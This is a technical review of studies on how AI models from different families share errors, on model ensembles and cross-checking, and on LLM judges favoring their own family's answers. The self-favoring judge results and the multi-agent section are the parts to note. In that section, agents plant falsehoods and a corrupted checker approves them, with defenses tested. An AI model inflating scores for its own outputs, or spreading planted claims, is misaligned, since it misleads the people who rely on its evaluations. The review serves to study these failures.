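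To measure how often two models make the same mistake, the researchers ran each model five times on ten standard tests and compared every answer from one model with every answer from another. Among the comparisons where at least one answer was wrong, they calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected this share for the models' error rates and for how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answers.

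Models whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer errors on all ten tests. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Agreement on errors, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

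Tieman and Markou found a weak signal that could be useful because it requires only returned text and so works with closed models. Its correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks, so choosing a checker by this signal would often give the wrong one. The result also depends on the adjustments. Before they removed the effect of character frequencies, greater distance between models went with slightly more shared failure. When they controlled only for accuracy, the correlation ranged from −0.026 to −0.143, depending on the form of the adjustment. They did not test whether choosing checkers by this measure makes a system more accurate.

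### Multiple choice and free text

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which can inflate agreement because there are few ways to be wrong. Two models that miss a four-option question have only three wrong answers to choose from, compared with thousands of towns if they invent a birthplace. Preferences for certain answer letters can add to the overlap. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that such preferences were the largest common pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill. But one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, caused most of that pattern, so letter preference probably doesn't explain much of the overlap between stronger models.

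Multiple choice can also hide questions that no model can answer. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that all would miss it is less than one in a million. Chen gave the same 79 GPQA questions to a group of models with and without the options. With the options, there was no question that every model got wrong, but without them there were ten (12.7%). This shows that the models failed on the same questions, but not that they gave the same wrong answers.

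In free text, how much models' hallucinations overlap depends on what they invent. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined hallucinations in Rust code and found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other hallucinations. Module names often follow an obvious pattern, so several models may arrive at the same plausible but false name, while other errors depend more on the particular program. Ding saw something similar in mathematics, where a model's wrong answers on AIME were often scattered rather than concentrated on one number.

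Different models' errors are more alike on numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not measurably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. For single answers, the correlation was 0.91 within one model and 0.59 between models, so asking a second model was still a better check than asking the same model again.

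*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

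There is little direct evidence on whether different families hallucinate the same facts. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, and other models tried to answer them. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models may treat the same answers as plausible, but the wording of the options could also have given the intended answer away.

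*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found much less overlap across eight model settings. At least one setting failed on 1,489 of the 2,925 questions, but all eight failed on only ten. In those ten, a strong association pointed to the wrong answer, while a less obvious fact ruled it out. For each of the other 1,479, at least one setting gave the right answer, but a system would still have to identify it.

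None of these studies measured how often current Claude, GPT and Gemini models invent the same false detail in a long answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because methods for scoring free text were still immature, and Jo and colleagues say it is unclear what independence should look like in free text. A developer can count shared errors by giving the models it plans to use the same sample of real requests and having people check which false statements match.

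## When does a mixed group of models beat the best single model?

Shared errors limit how much a second model can add, but its accuracy matters too. Even if the models' errors are unrelated, weaker models can outvote the best one and make the group less accurate than the best model alone.

### Equal budgets

Suppose a developer draws ten answers from each of four models and keeps the most common one. Comparing that answer with a single answer from the best model would favor the group, because many models also improve when the most common of their own answers is kept. A fair test would also draw 40 answers from the best model and keep the most common one.

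The result also depends on which member the group is compared with. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) compared each group with its best, median and worst members, letting each member generate as many answers as the whole group. If three models scored 80%, 74% and 65% alone and the group scored 78%, the group would be a good choice for a developer who can't tell which model suits the task, but a developer who already knows would do better with the best model alone.

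Suppose the best model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and two helpers join it in a majority vote. The helpers change the outcome only when both disagree with the best model. If all errors are independent, the vote beats the best model when the product of the helpers' odds of being right exceeds the best model's odds. A 90% model has odds of 9 to 1, so two helpers of equal accuracy each need odds better than 3 to 1, or more than 75% accuracy.

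A majority vote between one model that is 90% accurate and two that are 80% accurate is 92.8% accurate if the three models' errors are independent. If the two weaker models are both wrong on 10% of the questions, so that they share half their errors, the vote's accuracy falls to 88%, below that of the best model alone.

### Semantic entropy

A group can also be useful for detecting doubtful answers, even when its vote is no more accurate. Till and colleagues measured doubt with semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. It is the entropy formula applied to answers grouped by meaning:

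semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the entropy is about 0.80. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed.

Ten identical wrong answers from model A have an entropy of 0, but replacing five of them with correct ones from model B raises it to 0.69. But the entropy is also 0.69 if A is right and B is wrong, so a weak second model causes false alarms.

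### Groups drawn from 15 models

Till and colleagues built their groups from 15 models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models and two closed models from Amazon. None were Claude models. The 11 tasks covered mathematics, science, common misconceptions and eight academic subjects. Each group had up to 40 answers per question, divided equally among its members.

The researchers scored every model on ten other subjects so they could choose groups without using the test questions. They called a group strong if its members averaged at least 70% and well matched if the standard deviation of their scores was at most 5 points. The table compares the groups with their best members. AUC here is the probability that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one. The changes are relative, so a 1.33% gain would raise an accuracy of 75% to about 76%.

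| Groups | Number tested | Change in accuracy | Groups more accurate | Change in AUC | Groups with higher AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | +1.33% | 92% | +1.84% | 92% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.43% | 95% | +1.17% | 81% |
| Well matched | 928 | +1.24% | 90% | +0.87% | 68% |
| Random | 1,000 | +0.22% | 66% | −4.03% | 8% |

Matching the members of strong groups barely changed their accuracy but made them better at detecting errors. Random groups still had a slight advantage in accuracy, but their entropy was usually worse at detecting errors than the entropy of one of their own members.

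Till and colleagues suggest that strong models make more consistent mistakes. A weak model tends to guess differently each time, so its own samples already reveal its uncertainty. A strong model may repeat one plausible error, which only another model's answers would expose. They also found that weak members of a group often disagree with correct answers, which makes those answers look doubtful. One group of weak models had an AUC of 0.663, compared with 0.690 for its best member. But when that group agreed, its answers were more reliable than those the best member gave consistently across its own samples.

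The gains were larger for systems that can abstain. Till and colleagues averaged accuracy over a range of abstention rates, with the system abstaining first on the questions it was least certain about. By this measure, each of the 586 strong, well-matched groups beat its best member, by 2.75% on average.

Those 586 groups are far from independent, because the same models appear in many of them. Ten models can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. The 92% success rate therefore shows that the gain didn't depend on one lucky combination, but not how often groups of entirely different models would succeed.

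The study also mixed models that were not necessarily from different families. Its pool had three Mistral models, two Llamas and two Gemmas, and the results don't separate groups that included more than one family from those that didn't. No one appears to have repeated the comparison on 2026 models while giving the best member as many answers as the whole group.

### A vote on Colombian law

A newer test that included Claude and Llama was less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Every model answered once, at temperature zero and without web access. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 90.5%.

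| Model | Accuracy alone | Change if the vote replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | −6.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% | −2.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | −1.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.3% | +4.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (the median model) | 72.8% | +11.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.2% | +18.1 points |

The vote got 48 questions wrong, 19 more than Gemini's 29, so the two can have differed in correctness on at most 77 questions. Even if they differed on all 77, McNemar's test gives a χ² of 4.7, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The vote also used 15 answers to Gemini's one, and letting Gemini use 15 as well would probably not have narrowed the gap.

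The Colombian vote beat its median member by a wide margin, as did nearly all of Till and colleagues' groups. The two studies differ on whether a group can beat its best member, and the range of abilities is a likely reason. Most of the 15 models in the Colombian vote were much weaker than Gemini. Their scores on Colombian law have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, twice the limit for a well-matched group, although the two figures come from different tests.

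The subject matter may also have favored one model. A group gains more if its members are good at different things, but the Colombian questions all came from one country's law, and the models ranked in much the same order in most of its branches. Till and colleagues averaged results over 11 varied tasks, and they expect mixed groups to do less well on a narrow subject where one model is clearly best.

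The models also tended to choose the same wrong option when they failed, which Manrique and colleagues consider the main reason the vote lost. They didn't test a vote among only the four best models, which all scored above 85%, or one that gave stronger models more weight. Their conclusion that no unsupervised way of combining the answers would recover the missing accuracy goes further than their experiment, which tested only an equal vote for every model.

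At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively knew the answers. A method that always picked the right answer when a model gave it would need information beyond the models' answers.

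### Asking a second model to check

A second model can check an answer without voting on it. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this approach on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 rewords the question ten times and answers each rewording, and a second model answers the original question and the rewordings. GPT-3.5 then compares each question and answer with the original pair, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. If the pairs often disagree, the system flags the original answer as a likely hallucination.

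In one example, the target model wrongly answers that 3691 is not a prime number and repeats the mistake when asked again. When asked whether 3691's only factors are itself and one, it correctly answers yes. The second model also answers the original question correctly, so either rephrasing the question or asking the second model would expose the error.

The second models were Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B, a fine-tuned version of the original Llama. The table gives the share of false answers caught for two sets of artificial questions, about prime numbers and US senators, and the AUC for the other two sets.

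| Test | Same question repeated | Reworded, GPT-3.5 only | Reworded, with Falcon | Reworded, with Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 48.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| US senators | 29.6% | 97.0% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement came from rewording the question, which doesn't require a second model family. Adding Guanaco improved results on prime numbers and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. It made no difference on Natural Questions and worsened results on senators, where both second models often declined to answer. The first two rows contain only false answers, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them.

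Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, found a similar alternative to a second model, which was to ask the same model in another language. Their system, Rowen, searches the web only when ChatGPT's answers conflict with those of a checker, then uses the results to correct the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several reasoning steps, ChatGPT alone was right 61.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.4% with Alibaba's Qwen-Max as the checker, to 74.0% with ChatGPT's own answers in Chinese as the check instead, and to 75.6% with both. These gains include the benefit of retrieval, since the corrections came from web pages.

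### Calling the second model only when the first is unsure

Checking every answer with a second model can cost more than producing the answers. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, therefore call the second model, or verifier, for only some questions. The system works as follows:

1. The target answers the question ten times, and a small language model estimates how far each answer implies the others. Disagreement is 1 minus the average of these estimates.
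2. If disagreement is low, the system accepts the answer. If it is high, the system flags a hallucination.
3. If disagreement falls between the two thresholds, the verifier also answers ten times. The system then flags a hallucination if the two models' answers disagree too much.

Adding a verifier means more samples as well as a second model, so the comparison with ten answers from the target alone isn't quite equal. The extra samples probably explain little of the gain, though. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of more answers from the same model leveled off after three to five. They also trained a neural network to estimate the best performance possible with the target's ten answers, and existing methods already came close to it. Adding a verifier's answers raised that limit, even when the verifier was weaker than the target.

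The researchers tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models: Llama 3 70B, Llama 2 70B, Llama 2 13B, Mixtral 8x7B and Merlinite 7B. When Llama 3 70B checked the much smaller Merlinite, detection kept improving as the system called the verifier more often. When Llama 2 13B checked Llama 3 70B, detection improved at first and then declined, so a weak verifier helped most when it checked only some of the questions. Llama 3 70B was the best verifier when cost didn't matter, while Mixtral did especially well on a small budget. Six of the 20 pairs matched one Llama with another, so these results don't isolate the effect of changing families either.

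The next table averages the results for all targets with Llama 3 70B as the verifier.

| Question set | Largest gain in AUC | Verifier calls for 70% of the gain | Verifier calls for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% of questions | 86.5% of questions |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% of questions | 78.5% of questions |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% of questions | 72.0% of questions |

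Xue and colleagues describe this as high performance for very little computation, but getting nearly all the gain still required calling the verifier on about three-quarters or more of the questions. The added computation depends heavily on which models are paired. They estimate that calling a 70-billion-parameter verifier on 40% of a 7-billion-parameter target's questions adds four times the computation used for the target's own samples.

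Calling the verifier only for uncertain answers is also most likely to miss the errors a model repeats most consistently, which are the ones that most need a second opinion. Xue and colleagues give the example of a question about who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama 3 70B answered Elkie Brooks nine times out of ten, while Mixtral correctly answered Chris Rea all ten times. Disagreement between the two models was 0.922, but disagreement among Llama's own answers was only 0.183. If the lower threshold were 0.2, the system would accept Llama's answer without consulting Mixtral.

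### Is it better to sample the best model alone?

The longest-running dispute about mixed groups is over a different way of combining answers, called a mixture of agents, in which several models (the proposers) answer the question and another (the aggregator) writes a new answer from theirs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The score measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the response to a reference answer, not how often the response is true.

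In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the mixture needed different models. They replaced its six proposers with six samples from the strongest one, WizardLM-2 8x22B, and kept the same aggregator. The score rose from 59.1% for a two-layer mixture to 65.7%. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, while the other five proposers scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the original mixture included several much weaker answers.

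The result was similar on tests with correct answers. Li and colleagues used three small models, each best at one of general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about code. For each subject, six samples from its best model beat all 13 mixtures they tried. But to choose that model, a developer must know the subject of each question and which model handles it best. The best single model across all three subjects averaged 59.69%. Two of the mixtures did only slightly better, with 59.86% and 60.04%, and the other 11 did worse.

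Across about 70 combinations per subject, better proposers and more varied answers were both associated with better results, though proposer quality had the larger effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proposers' average accuracy added 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in diversity added 1.4 to 2.8. In another test, Li and colleagues had Qwen2 7B combine 30 of its own answers, then added a second model. Adding Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding a coding model that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%. FINCH-ZK also lost most of its gain when weaker samplers were added to its pool.

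Some of the winning "single-model" systems used two families. In the AlpacaEval test, WizardLM wrote the proposals and Qwen1.5 110B combined them. On the general knowledge test, six Llama 3.1 8B answers combined by Qwen2 7B scored 71.27%, compared with 70.73% for an equal mix of Llama and Qwen answers and 69.01% when Qwen both wrote and combined the answers. This is evidence against mixing the proposers, but it doesn't settle whether the aggregator should come from another family.

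*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that both sides overlooked the step that combines the answers. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues always had a model merge the proposals into a new text. The paper argues that diversity helps only if the system chooses well enough among the proposals, because more varied proposals include more bad answers as well as good ones. That fits the Colombian vote, where correct answers were available on nearly every question but there was no way to identify them.

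Choosing a group's members more carefully can also turn a loss to the best single model into a win. In one experiment in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), the best model alone scored 0.786 and a mixture of all eight models scored 0.757. A search for complementary models picked only Gemini and GPT models, leaving out the best individual performer, and this group scored 0.812. In another experiment, even the mixture of all the models beat the best one, 0.441 to 0.380. Developers therefore need to test particular groups on the intended task.

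### When models read each other's answers

In all these systems, the models answer separately before the system combines or compares their answers. In debate, each model reads the others' answers and may revise its own. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) reports that debate doesn't reliably beat simpler methods unless it is carefully tuned, and that voting can account for much of its apparent gain. Discussion can correct mistakes but can also spread them. Agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the models didn't reach it independently.

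*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) studied how errors spread among six agents built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading other agents' previous answers each time. The amplification factor is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, so a factor above 1 means errors increased.

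| Condition | False claims planted | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| Two agents plant matching falsehoods | 2,185 | 9.7% | 1.12 |
| One agent plants falsehoods | 2,720 | 12.8% | 1.28 |
| A corrupted checker approves false claims | 3,140 | 16.4% | 1.45 |

Errors grew when Jamshidi planted false claims or corrupted the checker, but not in ordinary discussion. Corrupting the checker had the largest effect, but that condition also involved the most false claims. Error amplification rises with the number of false claims planted, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of attack is worse.

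The hallucination rate during attacks also depended on how the agents communicated. It was 9.1% when they formed a ring and read only their neighbors' answers, 12.6% when every agent read every other agent's answers, and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents passed information to the rest. Of the three defenses Jamshidi tested separately, checking claims against outside evidence worked best, cutting the rate from 11.8% to 8.9%. Giving unreliable agents less influence cut it to 9.7%, and disconnecting them cut it to 10.4%.

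Some of Jamshidi's tables are inconsistent with each other, so the exact figures may be unreliable. For example, with the corrupted checker, the reported rate rises from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the last, which is an amplification factor of 1.84 rather than 1.45. But the tables consistently show that errors grew under attack and stayed level or fell without one.

The runs without an attack are also limited evidence that discussion is safe, because they contained few errors that could spread. The amplification factor measures only errors that pass from one model to another, not errors the models already shared, so it is exactly 1 if all six agents start with the same false belief and keep it.

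## Can a model from one family judge another fairly?

Most studies of long answers use a model as the judge because checking every claim by hand is slow. Many judges favor answers from their own family, though some do not, and several recent estimates put the advantage between zero and about 8 percentage points. Many reported gains from mitigation are no larger than 8 points or so. Judges also make many mistakes unrelated to family, and these can hide more than half of a real gain.

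### How a judge decides whether an answer is factual

Judging is easiest with a reference answer. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) gave each judge a question, a model's answer and a human annotator's reference answer, and asked only whether the model's answer contained the reference. Without a reference, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training. If it learned the wrong birthplace for someone, it may pass an answer that repeats the mistake and fail a correct one.

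A judge can also compare an answer with a source document. Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does this with 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. In one of its judging prompts, the judge labels every sentence of the response. If the document says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradicted and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. A single unsupported or contradicted claim fails the whole response. The judges also disqualify responses that avoid error by being vague, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3" when the user asked why revenue fell.

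Judging prompts transfer between models no more reliably than other prompts do. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven judging prompts on each judge model. The prompt that worked best for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which checks a response sentence by sentence, led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reject 35% of sound responses. Claude rejected 11% with the prompt that suited it best. GPT-4o passed 98% of the faulty responses when given a prompt adapted from a test of short answers.

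### How a biased judge creates or hides a gain

Suppose a Claude judge wrongly passes an extra 4 answers in 100 when Claude wrote them. If Claude writes the answers both before and after a mitigation, this bias raises both scores equally and cancels out, but it doesn't cancel if a different model writes the final text. When Claude rewrites Llama's answers without correcting anything, the score rises by 4 points and the mitigation seems to work. When Llama rewrites Claude's answers and corrects 4 in 100, the judge no longer passes the extra 4, so the score stays the same.

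The advantage a model gets from a lenient judge can shrink as its answers improve. A judge that overlooks a fifth of a model's errors will count 32 of 40 errors before a mitigation and 16 of 20 after it. The measured drop is 16 errors instead of 20, although the measured reduction of 50% is still correct.

Changing the judge can change a score more than the mitigation does. In FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o's responses passed 87.4% of the time when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them and 73.8% when GPT-4o did. A developer who switched judges halfway through an experiment could mistake this difference for a change in the answers. Judges can also pass a rewrite for reasons unrelated to model family, which may be why so many of the answers Llama rewrote in the FINCH-ZK study passed despite having the wrong option.

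### The crossed design

To measure same-family preference, a researcher has judges from two families each score answers from both. These are invented pass rates:

| | Claude's answers | Llama's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Llama judge | 76% | 74% | 2 points |

No single number here shows bias, because Claude's answers may be better and one judge may be stricter. But a difference in quality should affect both rows, and a difference in strictness should affect both columns. Subtracting one gap from the other should remove both effects, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8 points. Two same-family pairings contribute to this total, so the preference averages 4 points per pairing. The averages also differ by 4 points, with judges passing 77% of answers from their own family and 73% from the other.

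The pass rates don't show which judge is wrong. If Claude's true lead is 2 points, the Claude judge caused the whole discrepancy, and if it is 10 points, the Llama judge did.

Human labels can settle this. Suppose people find that 76 of Claude's 100 answers and 70 of Llama's 100 are sound. Each judge could then be right about the other family while passing four faulty answers from its own. If people instead find 80 and 74 sound answers, each judge could be right about its own family while rejecting four sound answers from the other, perhaps because they contain true details that the judge never learned. The pass rates are the same in both cases, but the judges are too lenient toward their own families only in the first.

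Even that leniency may come from shared errors rather than favoritism. A Llama judge might pass a false date in a Llama answer because both models learned it. A researcher could test this by inserting the same date into an answer written by Claude. A shared error would lead the judge to pass both answers, while favoritism toward its own family's style would lead it to pass only Llama's.

Jacovi and colleagues published enough scores to apply the crossed design to real judges. The table shows their results averaged across the public and private halves of FACTS Grounding, before disqualifications.

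| Responses from | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

The preference is 3.6 points for the Claude and GPT-4o pair, 1.5 for Claude and Gemini, and 0.9 for Gemini and GPT-4o. Only the first figure is clearly larger than chance would produce. Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average, but don't explain how they calculated this.

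These judges were scoring their own responses. The same calculation on a smaller model from each family (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) gives an average of about −0.3 points, so there is no sign that judges generally favor other models from their own family. One of the three comparisons, between Gemini and GPT, gives −4.3 points, as if each judge favored the other's family. Most of that is due to the Gemini judge's leniency, because passing so many responses leaves little room for a large gap between two models' pass rates. The two judges nearly agree when the comparison uses odds instead. Flash's odds of passing are 2.2 times those of GPT-4o mini with the Gemini judge and 2.5 times with the GPT judge.

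### Evidence that judges favor their own family

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B summarize news articles and then choose the better of two summaries. For each pair of models, the average probabilities that the two assigned to their own summaries being better added up to more than 1. Since both judges were comparing the same texts, at least one must have favored itself. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Among fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, those better at recognizing their own writing favored it more.

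That study had no human ratings of the summaries. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected them for 5,364 answers from nine models, with three people scoring each answer on every quality they measured. The same nine models also acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

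β measures how closely a judge's scores follow people's scores. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and the judge adds 0.25 to the score of its own answer. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models favored their own answers, and Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most scores were between 0.90 and 1, but comparable to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored themselves more when scoring correctness, which included factual accuracy, than when scoring most other qualities. Their scores in a hallucination study might therefore be more biased than the overall averages suggest.

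Human ratings are uncertain, so *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also uses tasks that a program can check. Judges decided whether code would pass certain tests and whether answers followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. Counting only answers that failed, the researchers divided the share of a judge's own answers that it wrongly passed by the share it wrongly passed from other families. A ratio of 1 means no preference. A judge that passes 6% of its own failed answers and 3% of those from other families has a ratio of 2.

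| Judge | Code | Instructions | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed code that had failed its tests, whichever model wrote it, and small rates can produce a large ratio. The errors in GPT-5's own code may also be harder to spot. Among answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower, between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. A model that writes a bug because it misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again as a judge, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

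Qwen's ratio on instructions is the only one in the table clearly different from 1. The medical answers had no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges, which probably understates the preference. Even so, GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to its scoring of other models. Maverick judged its own failures more harshly than other models' failures. So the same provider's model can be nearly neutral on one task and biased on another.

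Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a crossed design to isolate judges' preference for models in their own family. Judges from four open-weight families made 9,312 pairwise comparisons of answers, never judging their own. Answers won more often when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote them than when it came from another. The increase was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

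In their data, the Qwen and Yi judges showed the same preference for their own family's answers when the answers were held fixed and only the judge changed. Without this crossed comparison, the Qwen judge would seem more biased, because it preferred Qwen's answers to other families' by 16 points, while the Yi judge showed almost no preference for Yi's. That difference arose because all the judges rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

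To check whether differences in quality explained the result, Awuni and colleagues used 248 comparisons on which two human annotators agreed. Accounting for the human verdict did not reduce the same-family effect. The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labeled, so finer differences in quality could still contribute to the effect. The prompts were general requests, and a judge that prefers its family's style in an essay might still detect a false date.

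### Failures to find it

Other recent results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges scored their own families 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, but Qwen scored its own family 2.8 points lower. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of generated text, which removed differences in writing style. Without labels showing who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, leaving a small bias against the judge's own selections. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

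*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports "no consistent advantage" for a judge's own family, using GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges. In its published scores, however, the crossed calculation for GPT and Gemini gives −1.5 points per pairing on description quality but 5.5 on task accuracy, which suggests some preference for the judge's own family on the second measure. Both judges ranked the models in the same order on task accuracy, so the preference didn't change which model came first.

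Researchers also disagree about the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Accounting for this familiarity cut the same-family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and a judge's ability to recognize its own answers than to how predictable the text was. Chae and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on style or familiarity, since the preference vanished when there was no prose to recognize. If style is the cause, judges might also favor models from other families that were trained on their own family's output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that judges favor models whose errors resemble their own, which also suggests that family name may not be the best guide to which models a judge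 will favor.

### What a panel removes and what it leaves

A common remedy is to combine judges from several families. Verga and colleagues used Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which voted on whether an answer matched the reference. They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge and a person each pass 80% of answers, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69.

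The panel's κ on Natural Questions was 0.763, compared with 0.749 for Haiku alone and 0.627 for GPT-4. Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. The panel's main advantage was consistency across the models it scored. On a harder version of HotpotQA, its differences from human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst single judge.

GPT-4 was a poor judge here partly because it brought in outside knowledge when it only had to match two answers. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its κ from 0.627 to 0.725. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so a developer who replaces a judge should retest the prompt.

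Averaging scores from several judges dilutes same-family preference. If one of three judges gives its own family 4 extra points, the panel's average rises by only 1.3. When every family under test has one equally biased judge on the panel, each gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't distort comparisons between them. A family with no judge gets no bonus and starts 1.3 points behind. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, or a factual error they all make. Leading commercial models from different providers make many of the same errors when judging.

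Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including judges from different families. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested having a second model audit the judge's verdict. When a misleading appeal to authority accompanied the question, a Qwen auditor raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o did better than the Qwen auditor on three of the four biases tested, but this may be only because it is a more capable auditor. No single model reached 91% accuracy under all four biases.

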